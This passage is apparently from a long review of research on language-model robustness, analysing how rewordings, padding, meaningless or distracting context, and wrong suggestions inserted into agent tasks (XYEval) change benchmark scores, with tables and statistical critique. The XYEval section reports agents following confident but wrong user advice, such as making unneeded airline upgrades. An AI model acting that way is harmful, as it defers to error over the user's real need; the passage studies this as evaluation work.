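No human checked the rewordings or the grading. To test their method, Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models as writer, validator and judge. The ranking of models by fragility stayed almost the same, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. But the average share of problems lost fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%, so about a quarter of the measured loss depends on which models do the checking. This drop of 11.9 points is outside the confidence intervals, which extend about 4 points on either side, although Thakur and colleagues describe it as within them.

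The books problem shows what a validator could miss. In the published excerpt, the sub-question version asks how much thinner the third book is than the second, a number that the original problem supplies. If the rest of that version does not supply it, Phi-4 was right to reply that it lacked information. Sub-questions were also the most damaging type of rewording overall, so a human check of this type would be especially useful. Qwen3-8B's score of 48.0% on GSM8K also looks odd, since the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.6%. The low score may reflect cut-off or misread answers more than weak arithmetic.

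### One score for each change

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied each of fifteen kinds of change to every question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. They divided the changes into four groups: word-level noise, such as typos and stray spaces; quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt; added phrases, such as a persona or an emotional appeal; and three kinds of paraphrase. They averaged the scores over the six benchmarks and reported the drop, in percentage points, under the worst variant in each group.

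| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues' overall figure for each model is the mean of its four group maxima, so it is neither an average over all changes nor a worst case. For Qwen3-8B, this figure is 6.6 points, while the mean over all fifteen changes is 2.4 points. The largest single drop is 16.5 points, a fifth of the model's score, and comes from putting five quotation marks before and after the prompt. An evaluator who saw only the 2.4-point mean would have little reason to suspect a drop that large. Because the drop is averaged over six benchmarks, it is hard to attribute to chance.

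The largest drops do not always reflect worse reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 33.1% to 10.7% under the same padding when the prompt also contained worked examples. Guessing among four or five options would give a higher score, so the scoring program probably could not read many of the model's answers. On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming tasks, models copied split words from the prompt into their code, and the code no longer ran.

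Genuine paraphrases did little harm in this experiment. The worst of the three lowered the score by less than 1.2 points for seven of the eight models, all except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases by a language model may make questions easier by standardising their language. The small drops are compatible with the large ones in BenchDrift, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones in the score under one paraphrase but not in a per-question worst case.

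A second measure by Romanou and colleagues shows how much changes beneath these net figures. They divide the variance of a model's right and wrong answers into a part between questions and a part within them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_q\big(\bar s(q)\big)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\operatorname{Var}_v\, s(q,v)\big]}_{\text{within questions}},$$

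where $\bar s(q)$ is the model's mean score on question $q$ over all versions. Their brittleness score is the share of the total that lies within questions. A model that always fails the same questions has a brittleness of zero. A model that is equally likely to fail any question under any version has a brittleness close to one, because its questions do not differ except by luck. Most of the open models came out near one half, and the two commercial models above one quarter. Each model answered each version only once, so the within-question part includes any random variation between runs, and Romanou and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on the effect of the wording.

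A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The alteration can be very small, since two neighbours trading places in a list of six still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines had a larger effect, with average correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples. This is about the correlation that would result if one model moved three places. Some reordering would be expected even without any change, because models with nearly equal scores can trade places by chance.

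Unlike BenchDrift, this experiment included human checks. Three annotators examined samples of the four riskiest word-level changes. A judge model then examined 2,400 pairs and found five that had lost essential information. The judge agreed with the annotators on 94% of the items both had assessed. If the agreement rate and the judge's count of five refer to the same yes-or-no question, the annotators must have objected to several percent of the items, far more than the judge's 0.2%. Errors in several percent of items would matter mainly for a per-question worst case.

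Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, relaxed the requirement that rewordings keep the same meaning. They extended IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether models follow instructions, and on which the best models score close to the maximum. Their version, IFEval++, adds "cousin prompts", which express a similar intention with small differences in phrasing, context or task. The metric reliable@k measures whether a model performs consistently across these prompts. Among 46 models, performance fell by up to 61.8%.

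That figure is the largest drop among 46 models, so it does not describe a typical model. Cousin prompts may also differ in difficulty, so some of the drop may come from harder tasks rather than sensitivity to wording. If a metric of this kind requires success on all $k$ cousins, the counting argument applies to it too, and scores at different values of $k$ are not comparable.

### Competence and robustness

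Two of these research groups draw opposite conclusions about strong models. Thakur and colleagues argue that sensitivity to wording does not fade as models improve, and that the best models on a benchmark depend most on the particular wording they receive. For every combination of model and benchmark with an original score above 60%, the model lost more right answers than it gained after rewording. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered that task, so researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

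Much of the disagreement disappears when both sides use the same denominator. Thakur and colleagues count lost answers as a share of all problems, though a model can lose only answers it originally had right. Their GSM8K results can also be used to calculate the share of originally right answers that each model lost under at least one rewording, and the share of problems on which each model was always right or always wrong.

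| Model | Original score | Points lost | Share of right answers lost | Always right or always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 56.8 | 60% | 39% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 55.2 | 59% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 60.0 | 68% | 29% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 71.0 | 82% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 63.8 | 77% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 45.6 | 94% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 43.6 | 91% | 16% |
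| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% | 46.6 | 97% | 13% |

The three weakest models lost the fewest points, but they lost nearly every answer they had originally gotten right. The two strongest kept about 40% of their correct answers. Robustness on GSM8K rises with competence when measured by either of the last two columns, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would predict.

Thakur and colleagues support their view with a nearly straight line: losses minus gains rise with the original score, with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.08. Such a line would appear even if competence made no difference to fragility. Suppose that every model lost a fixed share $a$ of its right answers and recovered a fixed share $b$ of its wrong ones. Then

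$$\text{losses} - \text{gains} = a\,S_0 - b\,(1-S_0) = (a+b)\,S_0 - b,$$

which is a line with slope $a+b$. In the pooled data, $a$ is about 77% and $b$ about 71%, so the slope would be 1.48. The measured slope is lower, as it would be if stronger models lost a smaller share of their right answers.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), which replaced words with synonyms throughout MMLU, shows the same effect of the denominator. In the Gemma 3 family, the drop in score grew with model size, from 2.7 points for the 1B model to 5.7, 8.7 and 9.5 points for the 4B, 12B and 27B models. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The four models lost 20%, 18%, 19% and 18% of their score above that level. By this measure, the larger models were about as robust as the smaller ones.

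The evidence for the opposing view also has limits. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open models on six datasets, with 100 examples from each, under 24 configurations. They counted a model as robust on an example if it gave the same output every time. Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in this measure, and models were much more consistent than they would have been if their errors were independent. On IMDB, where the task is to decide whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 95% to 97%. The models answered 81% to 94% of the examples consistently, compared with the 33% to 54% expected from independent errors.

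Those 24 configurations contain only two wordings, however, both of the shared instruction. They otherwise differ in the number of worked examples (two settings), the level of random noise (three) and the temperature (two). The models also gave only a short final answer, whereas the models in BenchDrift wrote out their reasoning and could go wrong at any step. GPT-OSS-20B was tested in both experiments. It answered 94% of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ dataset correctly and gave the same output under all configurations on 56% of them. On GSM8K, where its original score was similar, its answers were always right or always wrong on only 39% of the problems. Results from rewording the instruction for classification tasks that a model has mastered may therefore be of little use in predicting how it handles rewritten arithmetic problems.

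Accuracy does not fully determine robustness, even in the data of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. GPT-OSS-120B was only about one point more accurate than GPT-OSS-20B on BoolQ, but it was consistent on 78% of the questions. Much of the overall correlation comes from differences between datasets, whose average accuracy ranges from 45% to 97%. A separate robustness test still adds information for choosing between two models with similar scores on one task.

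A less accurate model can also score higher on measures of consistency if a task is so hard for it that it fails reliably. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested fourteen models on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables from an earlier benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest accuracy, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 63%. In BenchDrift, Mistral-7B was always right or always wrong on 53% of the MATH-Hard problems, the highest share of any model, and it was wrong on all of those problems.

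### Weak wordings and weak models

Researchers also disagree about what causes the failures. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the cause is the rewording rather than the model. For each model, they ranked 32 types of rewording by the share of correct answers that each type turned into wrong ones, and the rankings for any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. Cao and colleagues conclude that no feature independent of the model is likely to identify a bad prompt, because the worst paraphrases of a request differed from model to model.

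They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and is hard to interpret on its own, because its value for random rankings depends on the number of models. With $k$ models, it corresponds to an average correlation between pairs of rankings of

$$\bar\rho = \frac{kW-1}{k-1}.$$

For all seven models, W was 0.238 and $\bar\rho$ was 0.11. The two Gemma models had a W of 0.548. This is strong agreement on Cao and colleagues' scale, but two random rankings would have an average W of 0.5, and $\bar\rho$ was only 0.10. Both correlations were therefore about 0.1, compared with 0.77 in BenchDrift.

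A gap of this size can arise from averaging alone. The rank of one paraphrase in RobustAlpacaEval depends on one judgment of a model's response to one request. The rate for a type of rewording in BenchDrift combines results from many problems, so accidents of single answers and peculiarities of single problems largely cancel. If two models' results on single wordings have a correlation of $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between averages over $n$ comparable wordings:

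$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.11$, averaging over only 27 wordings gives a correlation of 0.77. Models' results can therefore correlate well across types of rewording even when they barely correlate across individual sentences.

This shows that the two results are compatible, though it does not prove that averaging explains everything. Cao and colleagues did not sort their paraphrases by type, so the slight agreement they found may be specific to each request and not carry over to others. They had also removed awkward paraphrases by hand, so the differences models could agree about were smaller than those between extra whitespace and a list of sub-questions. In BenchDrift, many types appear in far more than 27 problems. If noise were the only obstacle, averages over hundreds of problems should agree almost perfectly, so a correlation of 0.77 may partly reflect real differences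 between models.

Other experiments provide evidence for both sides. In the MMLU results of Kostić and colleagues, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points, while rearranging sentences lowered them by 1.64. All 23 models scored lower with synonyms than with rearranged sentences. The effect of this type of change was thus very consistent across models, but the synonyms may have altered the content. In one question, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Abraham Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities", which might make a knowledgeable person hesitate too.

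In the Brittlebench results, some types of change affected models very differently. Padding lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points and GPT-5's by less than one, while paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by more than five points and did not lower Llama-3.1-8B's. An evaluator can therefore use a list of generally harmful rewordings to decide what to test first, but a new model may have its largest drop under a change that barely affects other models.

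## Experiments with irrelevant text added to the question

An evaluator can also add irrelevant text to a question without changing the question itself. The right answer stays the same, which is uncertain for many rewordings. Such text is often present when models are in use, because an agent's input fills up with web pages, logs and earlier turns of a conversation.

In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy problems from GSM8K. A problem about fairground tickets, for example, might also mention how far a neighbour rides to the bus station. The paper reported the mean and the per-question worst case over about 40 versions of each problem. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, reasoning step by step and taking a majority vote over 20 attempts, solved 96% of the original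 problems and 88.1% of the altered ones, but it solved every version of only 30% of the problems. If its errors had been independent, that last figure would have been below 1%, so the failures clustered on certain problems.

### Ten contexts of meaningless text

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used meaningless text. They generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, such as "qzdk" and "pufozu", excluding any that occur in English. They used these pseudo-words to build ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and placed one context before the question as a separate message.

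Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and used 190 from a fourth, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten contexts. Six models ran without a separate reasoning phase, and the other two, whose reasoning cannot be turned off, ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

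Repeated sampling turns each entry $s(q,v)$ into an estimated probability of a right answer. With $s_0(q)$ for the probability without added text, the change on question $q$ is

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_v s(q,v) - s_0(q).$$

A negative value means harm, so the sign is opposite to that of a performance drop. The mean of $\Delta(q)$ over all questions is the change in the benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues add two metrics. Instability is the mean size of the change, regardless of direction:

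$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q |\Delta(q)|.$$

Worst-tail degradation, or tail drop for short, is a tail mean over questions, sorted by their change: the average loss among the worst-affected 10%.

Suppose the added text lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points on 50 of 500 questions, raises it by 20 points on another 50, and doesn't change it on the other 400. The mean change is zero, the instability is 4 points, and the tail drop is 20 points.

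This tail consists of questions, and each question's change is an average over ten contexts. The tail drop therefore does not give the score under the worst context, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. A question that fails under only one of the ten contexts loses at most 10 points.

### Estimating the noise floor

Both metrics would come out above zero even if the added text did nothing. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two groups of 20 answers will typically differ by about 16 points through luck alone. Instability counts such differences in either direction, and the tail drop collects the unluckiest ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate how much of each metric is luck by resampling answers that the models gave without any added text:

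1. For each question, they draw 20 answers at random, with replacement, from the model's 20 original answers. These stand in for the condition without added text.
2. From the same 20 answers they draw ten groups of two, which stand in for the ten contexts.
3. They calculate the instability and the tail drop from these stand-ins. No answer involved any added text, so every apparent change is noise.
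4. They repeat this 1,000 times. The average of each metric is its noise floor, which they subtract from the observed value.

Noise accounts for more than half of GPT-5.5's observed tail drop on both MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. On MMLU-Pro, the observed drop was 20.6 points and the noise floor was 10.6, which leaves 10.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, the observed drop was 16.9 points and the noise floor was 12.6, which leaves 4.3.

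Subtracting an average floor is only an approximation, so Zhang and colleagues also split the samples. They use one half of the answers to pick the worst-affected 10% of questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, then swap the halves and average over 200 random splits. If a question was picked because of chance errors in one half, those errors do not affect the loss measured in the other. The selection is still imperfect, and the questions it picks cannot have a larger true loss than the true worst 10%, so the estimate is too low on average.

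Even so, the split-sample estimate exceeds the noise-adjusted figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Subtracting the noise floor apparently removes too much, because the floor describes a tail selected by luck alone, while questions with large real losses enter the tail even without bad luck. The 95% confidence intervals for all 32 split-sample estimates lie above zero.

### Equal means and unequal tails

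The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro. The original scores are percentages and the other columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Original score | Mean change | Instability, adjusted | Tail drop, observed | Noise floor of tail drop | Tail drop, adjusted | Tail drop, split-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
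| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 30.7 | 11.0 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 29.9 | 14.0 | 15.9 | 20.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 35.2 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 26.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 | 12.5 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 25.8 | 8.2 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5 look equally robust by mean change, at +0.1 and +0.3 points, but Grok's adjusted tail drop is 21.4 points, more than twice GPT-5.5's 10.0. The split-sample estimates differ by 14 points, about 2.5 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Grok's mean barely changes because gains on other questions offset its losses. The same cancellation occurs when developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found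 145 comparisons in which the compressed model's accuracy exactly matched the original's, and in half of them more than 7% of individual results had changed.

Models with larger mean losses on MMLU-Pro tended to have larger tail drops. Mistral Large 3 had the largest of both, and GPT-5.4 had the second largest. Across the eight models, the correlation between mean change and tail drop was about −0.8, though it weakened to about −0.5 without Mistral. A clear fall in the mean was therefore a good reason to suspect a large tail drop, but a small change did not rule one out, since the five models whose mean moved by less than a point had tail drops from 10.0 to 21.4.

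The two measures differ more on other benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest mean loss on SimpleQA, 5.9 points, with a tail drop of 27.4 points. Mistral lost 1.8 points on average but 51.6 in the tail. On GPQA, the pseudo-words raised Gemini's score by 8.5 points, but its tail drop was still 21.5 points.

Tail drops on hard benchmarks should be compared with the model's original score, because a model can only lose answers it originally had right. GPT-4.1 answered only 3.8% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly, and its tail drop was 5.4 points there, against 19.7 on MMLU-Pro. The tail covers a tenth of the questions, so these losses come to 0.54 and 1.97 points of the whole test. As a share of the answers the model originally had right, the loss is larger on Humanity's Last Exam than on MMLU-Pro, at about 14% against 2.5%.

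Zhang and colleagues also compared open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU, post-training raised Gemma 4 12B's original score from 58.5% to 78.5% and moved its mean change from −0.5 to −0.1 points, but its tail drop rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. An evaluator looking only at the mean would have seen a slight improvement in robustness. For these models, they measured the probability of the right option directly and used shorter contexts, so the figures contain no sampling noise but are not comparable with those in the table.

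### Which questions change

The affected questions differ from model to model. The mean correlation between two models' per-question changes on MMLU-Pro was 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Any two models had about 17% of their worst-affected questions in common, where chance would give 10%. (Zhang and colleagues report this overlap as a Jaccard index of 0.09, the number of shared questions divided by the number in either tail.)

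Sampling noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the researchers checked whether each model's changes were reproducible. Changes calculated from two separate halves of a model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have appeared as at least 0.22. The changes were therefore reproducible but specific to each model, much as Cao and colleagues found for the worst paraphrases of a request. Even the original and post-trained versions of Gemma had a correlation of only 0.01 in a separate test.

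Within one model, different kinds of irrelevant text affected some of the same questions. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 random tokens, random web pages or 20 earlier questions and answers in place of pseudo-words. The mean correlation of its per-question changes across these types was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA correlation may be mostly an artefact. If they compared each type of text with the same 20 original answers to a question, chance error in those answers would shift all the changes in the same direction. Given the reliability of GPT-5.4's measurements, this could produce a correlation of about 0.2 on SimpleQA but only about 0.08 on MMLU-Pro.

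A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicts the size of the change when irrelevant text is added. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as $s_0(q)\,(1-s_0(q))$, which is highest when the model answers correctly half the time. For GPT-5.4, its rank correlation with the squared change was 0.66 when both were calculated from the same samples. Part of this correlation arose because measured changes are noisier for uncertain questions. With separate samples, the correlation fell to 0.21, although measurement noise would have limited it to about 0.43 in any case. Uncertainty had almost no correlation with the direction of the change, so it can help an evaluator choose questions to retest but cannot identify which answers the text will make worse. The question's ambiguity, as rated by three judge models, predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

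*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports a related pattern for small edits to French text. In all six models tested, the edits turned right answers wrong most often among the quarter of inputs where the model's first choice had the narrowest lead over its second.

The errors were often elementary. On MMLU-Pro questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by more than 20 points, 62% of the new errors were calculation mistakes. One question required computing 22 / 2 + 9. Without added text, GPT-5.4 first gave the wrong option, 19, and corrected itself to 20 while explaining. With the pseudo-words added, it gave the same wrong option and then justified it by writing that 11 + 9 = 19.

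### Length and reasoning effort

Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause measurable instability. Longer contexts generally did more harm, but GPT-5.5's tail drop stopped growing after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. The affected questions also changed with context length. For GPT-5.4, the per-question changes at 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. A test using only short contexts would not have found the questions that fail with long ones.

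Reasoning before answering removed much of the effect. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced its instability and tail drop, and raised its original score on MMLU-Pro from 81.2% to 87.9%. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its tail drop from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA. It helped less on SimpleQA, where the drop fell from 11.8 to 7.6, probably because extra steps help little when the model can't recall a fact. The large figures in the table come from models that answer almost immediately, so they likely overstate the problem for the same models at ordinary reasoning settings.

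Raising effort from medium to high did not further reduce the tail drop of either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved a different problem from the one posed or applied the wrong rule.

Long inputs can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found that irrelevant context made models write up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average for the same problems. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, four models' scores fell by 9% to 15%. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b at high effort wrote about 20% fewer reasoning tokens after pseudo-words, but GPT-5.4 wrote about 10% more. Both models' mean scores changed by less than half a point.

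### Irrelevant text that lowers the mean

Pseudo-words isolate the effect of adding text, but users don't send models 10,000 tokens of them. The near-zero mean change does not extend to all irrelevant text. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) took 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and added to each a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but was not needed. Mean accuracy across 38 models fell by 12.3 points, and 37 of the models did worse. Models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode. This is a single-author preprint with unpublished problems, but such a consistent loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

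The difference probably comes from how easily a model can mistake the added text for part of the problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as distracting text became more similar to the question, models reasoned for longer and answered less accurately. Extra reasoning helps with gibberish, which contains nothing to reason about, but a model may waste it on a plausible distraction.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, made a similar comparison using texts of equal length. Small open models had to find a four-digit code stated once in a long text. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieved the code at least 96% of the time in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was other statements of the same form, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same item, and a text with two conflicting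 codes arguably has no single right answer. Statements about other items did little harm in texts of up to 2,048 tokens, where Liu could isolate their effect.

Even empty filler can lower mean accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that the performance of five models fell substantially as inputs grew, including when the filler was whitespace. Liu measured Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU at 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. The two kinds of filler carried equally little meaning, but their effects on mean accuracy differed by more than 20 points.

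## Experiments with bad advice given to agents

Unlike irrelevant text, a wrong suggestion gives an agent something to follow, and can mislead it for many steps. The agent can also discover the mistake by running tests, looking things up and, in some settings, talking to the user. Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both how agents respond to bad advice and how much performance they lose, so their results can show how closely the two are linked.

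### Adding a wrong suggestion

XYEval is named after the XY problem, a programmers' term for asking about an attempted solution X when the real need is Y. A driver whose engine rattles, for example, might ask how to install a louder stereo. XYEval builds requests of this kind from an existing benchmark:

1. A generator, usually a language model, receives the task and its correct solution.
2. It writes a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as the wrong file to edit or the wrong tool to use. It phrases the suggestion as a confident opinion, usually beginning with "I think".
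3. The framework adds the suggestion to the instruction and leaves the environment and the grader unchanged.

An agent can ignore an opinion and still do everything the task requires, so the original solution remains correct.

| Benchmark | Task | Source of the suggestions | Tasks per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company | Rules written by experts | 278 |
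| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software bugs | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 500 or 200 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer software changes, often in several files | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 731 or 200 |
| Terminal-Bench | System administration and scripting | The tested model (Gemini models) or Gemini 3.5 Flash (the others) | 89 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions, answered without tools | The tested model | 2,500 or 500 |
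| MCP-Atlas | Research questions that require several tools | A language model | 500 or 100 |

The five tested models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three versions of Google's Gemini (3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash). The smaller samples were used for Claude and GPT-5.5, and on SWE-bench Pro also for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, 298 already contain a diagnosis or a proposed fix. For the main results, Wu and colleagues replaced this advice with the wrong suggestion, so the agents also lost any help the original advice gave. Losing that help seems to have had little effect. When the wrong suggestion was added to the original advice instead of replacing it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score stayed at 68.8%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 72.4% rather than 70.8%. Taking the reports apart and reassembling them with the original advice lowered each model's score by less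 than one point.

### Mean and largest drops

Wu and colleagues report a relative drop for each model on each benchmark. The means, maxima and ratios in the table are calculated from those drops, with each benchmark weighted equally, and do not appear in their paper.

| Model | Mean relative drop | Largest relative drop | Benchmark with the largest drop | Largest / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.3% | 46.7% | Terminal-Bench | 1.8 |
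| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.8% | 37.2% | τ²-bench | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.1% | 24.2% | Terminal-Bench | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13.1% | 26.5% | τ²-bench | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.2% | 16.2% | SWE-bench Pro | 1.4 |

Ranking the models by mean drop gives almost the same order as ranking them by largest drop. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash trade places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. The largest drop is from 1.2 to 2.0 times the mean, so the mean is less informative about its size. GPT-5.5 lost between 15.9% and 24.2% on every benchmark, while Gemini 3.7 Flash ranged from a gain of 2.4% on SWE-bench Pro to a loss of 26.5%.

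The close agreement between the rankings depends on how τ²-bench is scored. Its score is the unweighted average of three domains, so the airline domain counts for a third of the score even though it has only 50 of the 278 tasks. If every task counted equally, Gemini 3.7 Flash's drop on τ²-bench would be 20.4%, and the two rankings would agree completely. If each domain counted as a separate benchmark, every model would have its largest drop in the airline domain, and the rank correlation would fall to 0.3.

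| Model | Airline tasks solved originally (of 50) | Solved with bad advice | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 22 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42 | 21 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 45 | 21 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 26 | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 32 | 25.6% |

The order of the three Gemini models here is the reverse of their order by mean drop, but noise could easily explain this. With bad advice, they solved 22, 21 and 21 tasks. With three more successes, Gemini 3.7 Flash's drop would have been 46.7%, smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The gap between these two models' drops is less than 6 points, and each drop would have a standard error of 8 or 9 points if the runs with and without advice were independent.

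Noise is a much less likely explanation for the size of the airline drops. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost more than half of the airline tasks it had solved, four times its mean drop of 13.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 has a similar mean drop, 11.2%, but lost only a quarter of the airline tasks it had solved. The difference between the two models' airline drops is a little over two standard errors. This evidence is weaker because the airline domain attracted attention for its large drops.

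The rules of the airline tasks help explain the damage. The simulated customer claims to remember that upgrading to business class, or cancelling the reservation, will solve the problem. The customer drops the idea if the agent objects, but confirms it at any cost if the agent agrees. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that in τ-bench, the predecessor of this benchmark, the final state of the database must exactly match the single correct outcome. Under such a rule, one unnecessary upgrade fails the task, and the agent has no test that would reveal the mistake before it makes the change.

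It is also debatable whether an agent that complies in these tasks has made a mistake. In a published run from the retail domain, a customer wanted to change the colour of some T-shirts, then proposed cancelling the order instead. The agent stated the refund, obtained confirmation and cancelled. The grader counts this as a failure, but customers are normally entitled to cancel an order. For a bug report, it is much safer to assume that the advice leaves the task unchanged, because the tests determine whether the repair works.

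The model that plays the customer can affect the results too. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of coding sessions with simulated users, replacing a neutral user with a different one lowered the success rate of GPT-5.5 from 29.3% to 25.3% and that of Claude Opus 4.8 from 29.3% to 22.7%. The success rate of Kimi K2.6 rose slightly, from 13.3% to 14.7%. Differences of this size may be partly due to chance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also reports that audits of the original τ-bench found faults in its tasks and grading.

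### Comparing models across different tests

The benchmarks differ in much more than their advice, so the largest drop in XYEval is not the score of a worst variant. For example, agents can test a software repair, but they answer Humanity's Last Exam without tools. A benchmark may show a large drop because its suggestions are persuasive, because mistakes are hard to recover from, or because its grader is strict.

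On Terminal-Bench, the suggestions came from different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 46.7% drop came under suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT-5.5 received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A stronger model may write more convincing bad advice, or a model may find its own ideas especially plausible. On τ²-bench and the two SWE-bench sets, all five models faced suggestions from the same source. Over these three benchmarks, Gemini 3.7 Flash has the smallest mean drop, 11.5% against 14.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, but its largest drop is 26.5% against Claude's 16.2%. Which of these two models ranks as more robust therefore depends on whether an evaluator uses the mean or the largest drop.

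Sample sizes and reasoning settings also varied between models. Claude's smallest drop, 6.0% on MCP-Atlas, comes from 100 tasks, while the Gemini models were tested on 500. Claude used its maximum reasoning setting throughout, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash used a medium setting on most benchmarks. Wu and colleagues give no error bars for the drops.

They observe that models seemed more susceptible on easier benchmarks, where their original scores were higher, but the evidence for this is weak. Averaged over the five models, the rank correlation between a benchmark's original score and its relative drop is only 0.43. SWE-bench Verified has the second-highest original scores but the second-smallest drop.

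### Losses among solved tasks

The solved-only drop is the relative drop that Wu and colleagues compute on just the tasks an agent originally solved. With pass-or-fail grading, it equals $a(v)$, the share of originally right answers that turn wrong. Dividing the earlier formula for the performance drop by $S_0$ shows how the two measures are related:

$$R(v) = a(v) - \frac{1-S_0}{S_0}\,b(v),$$

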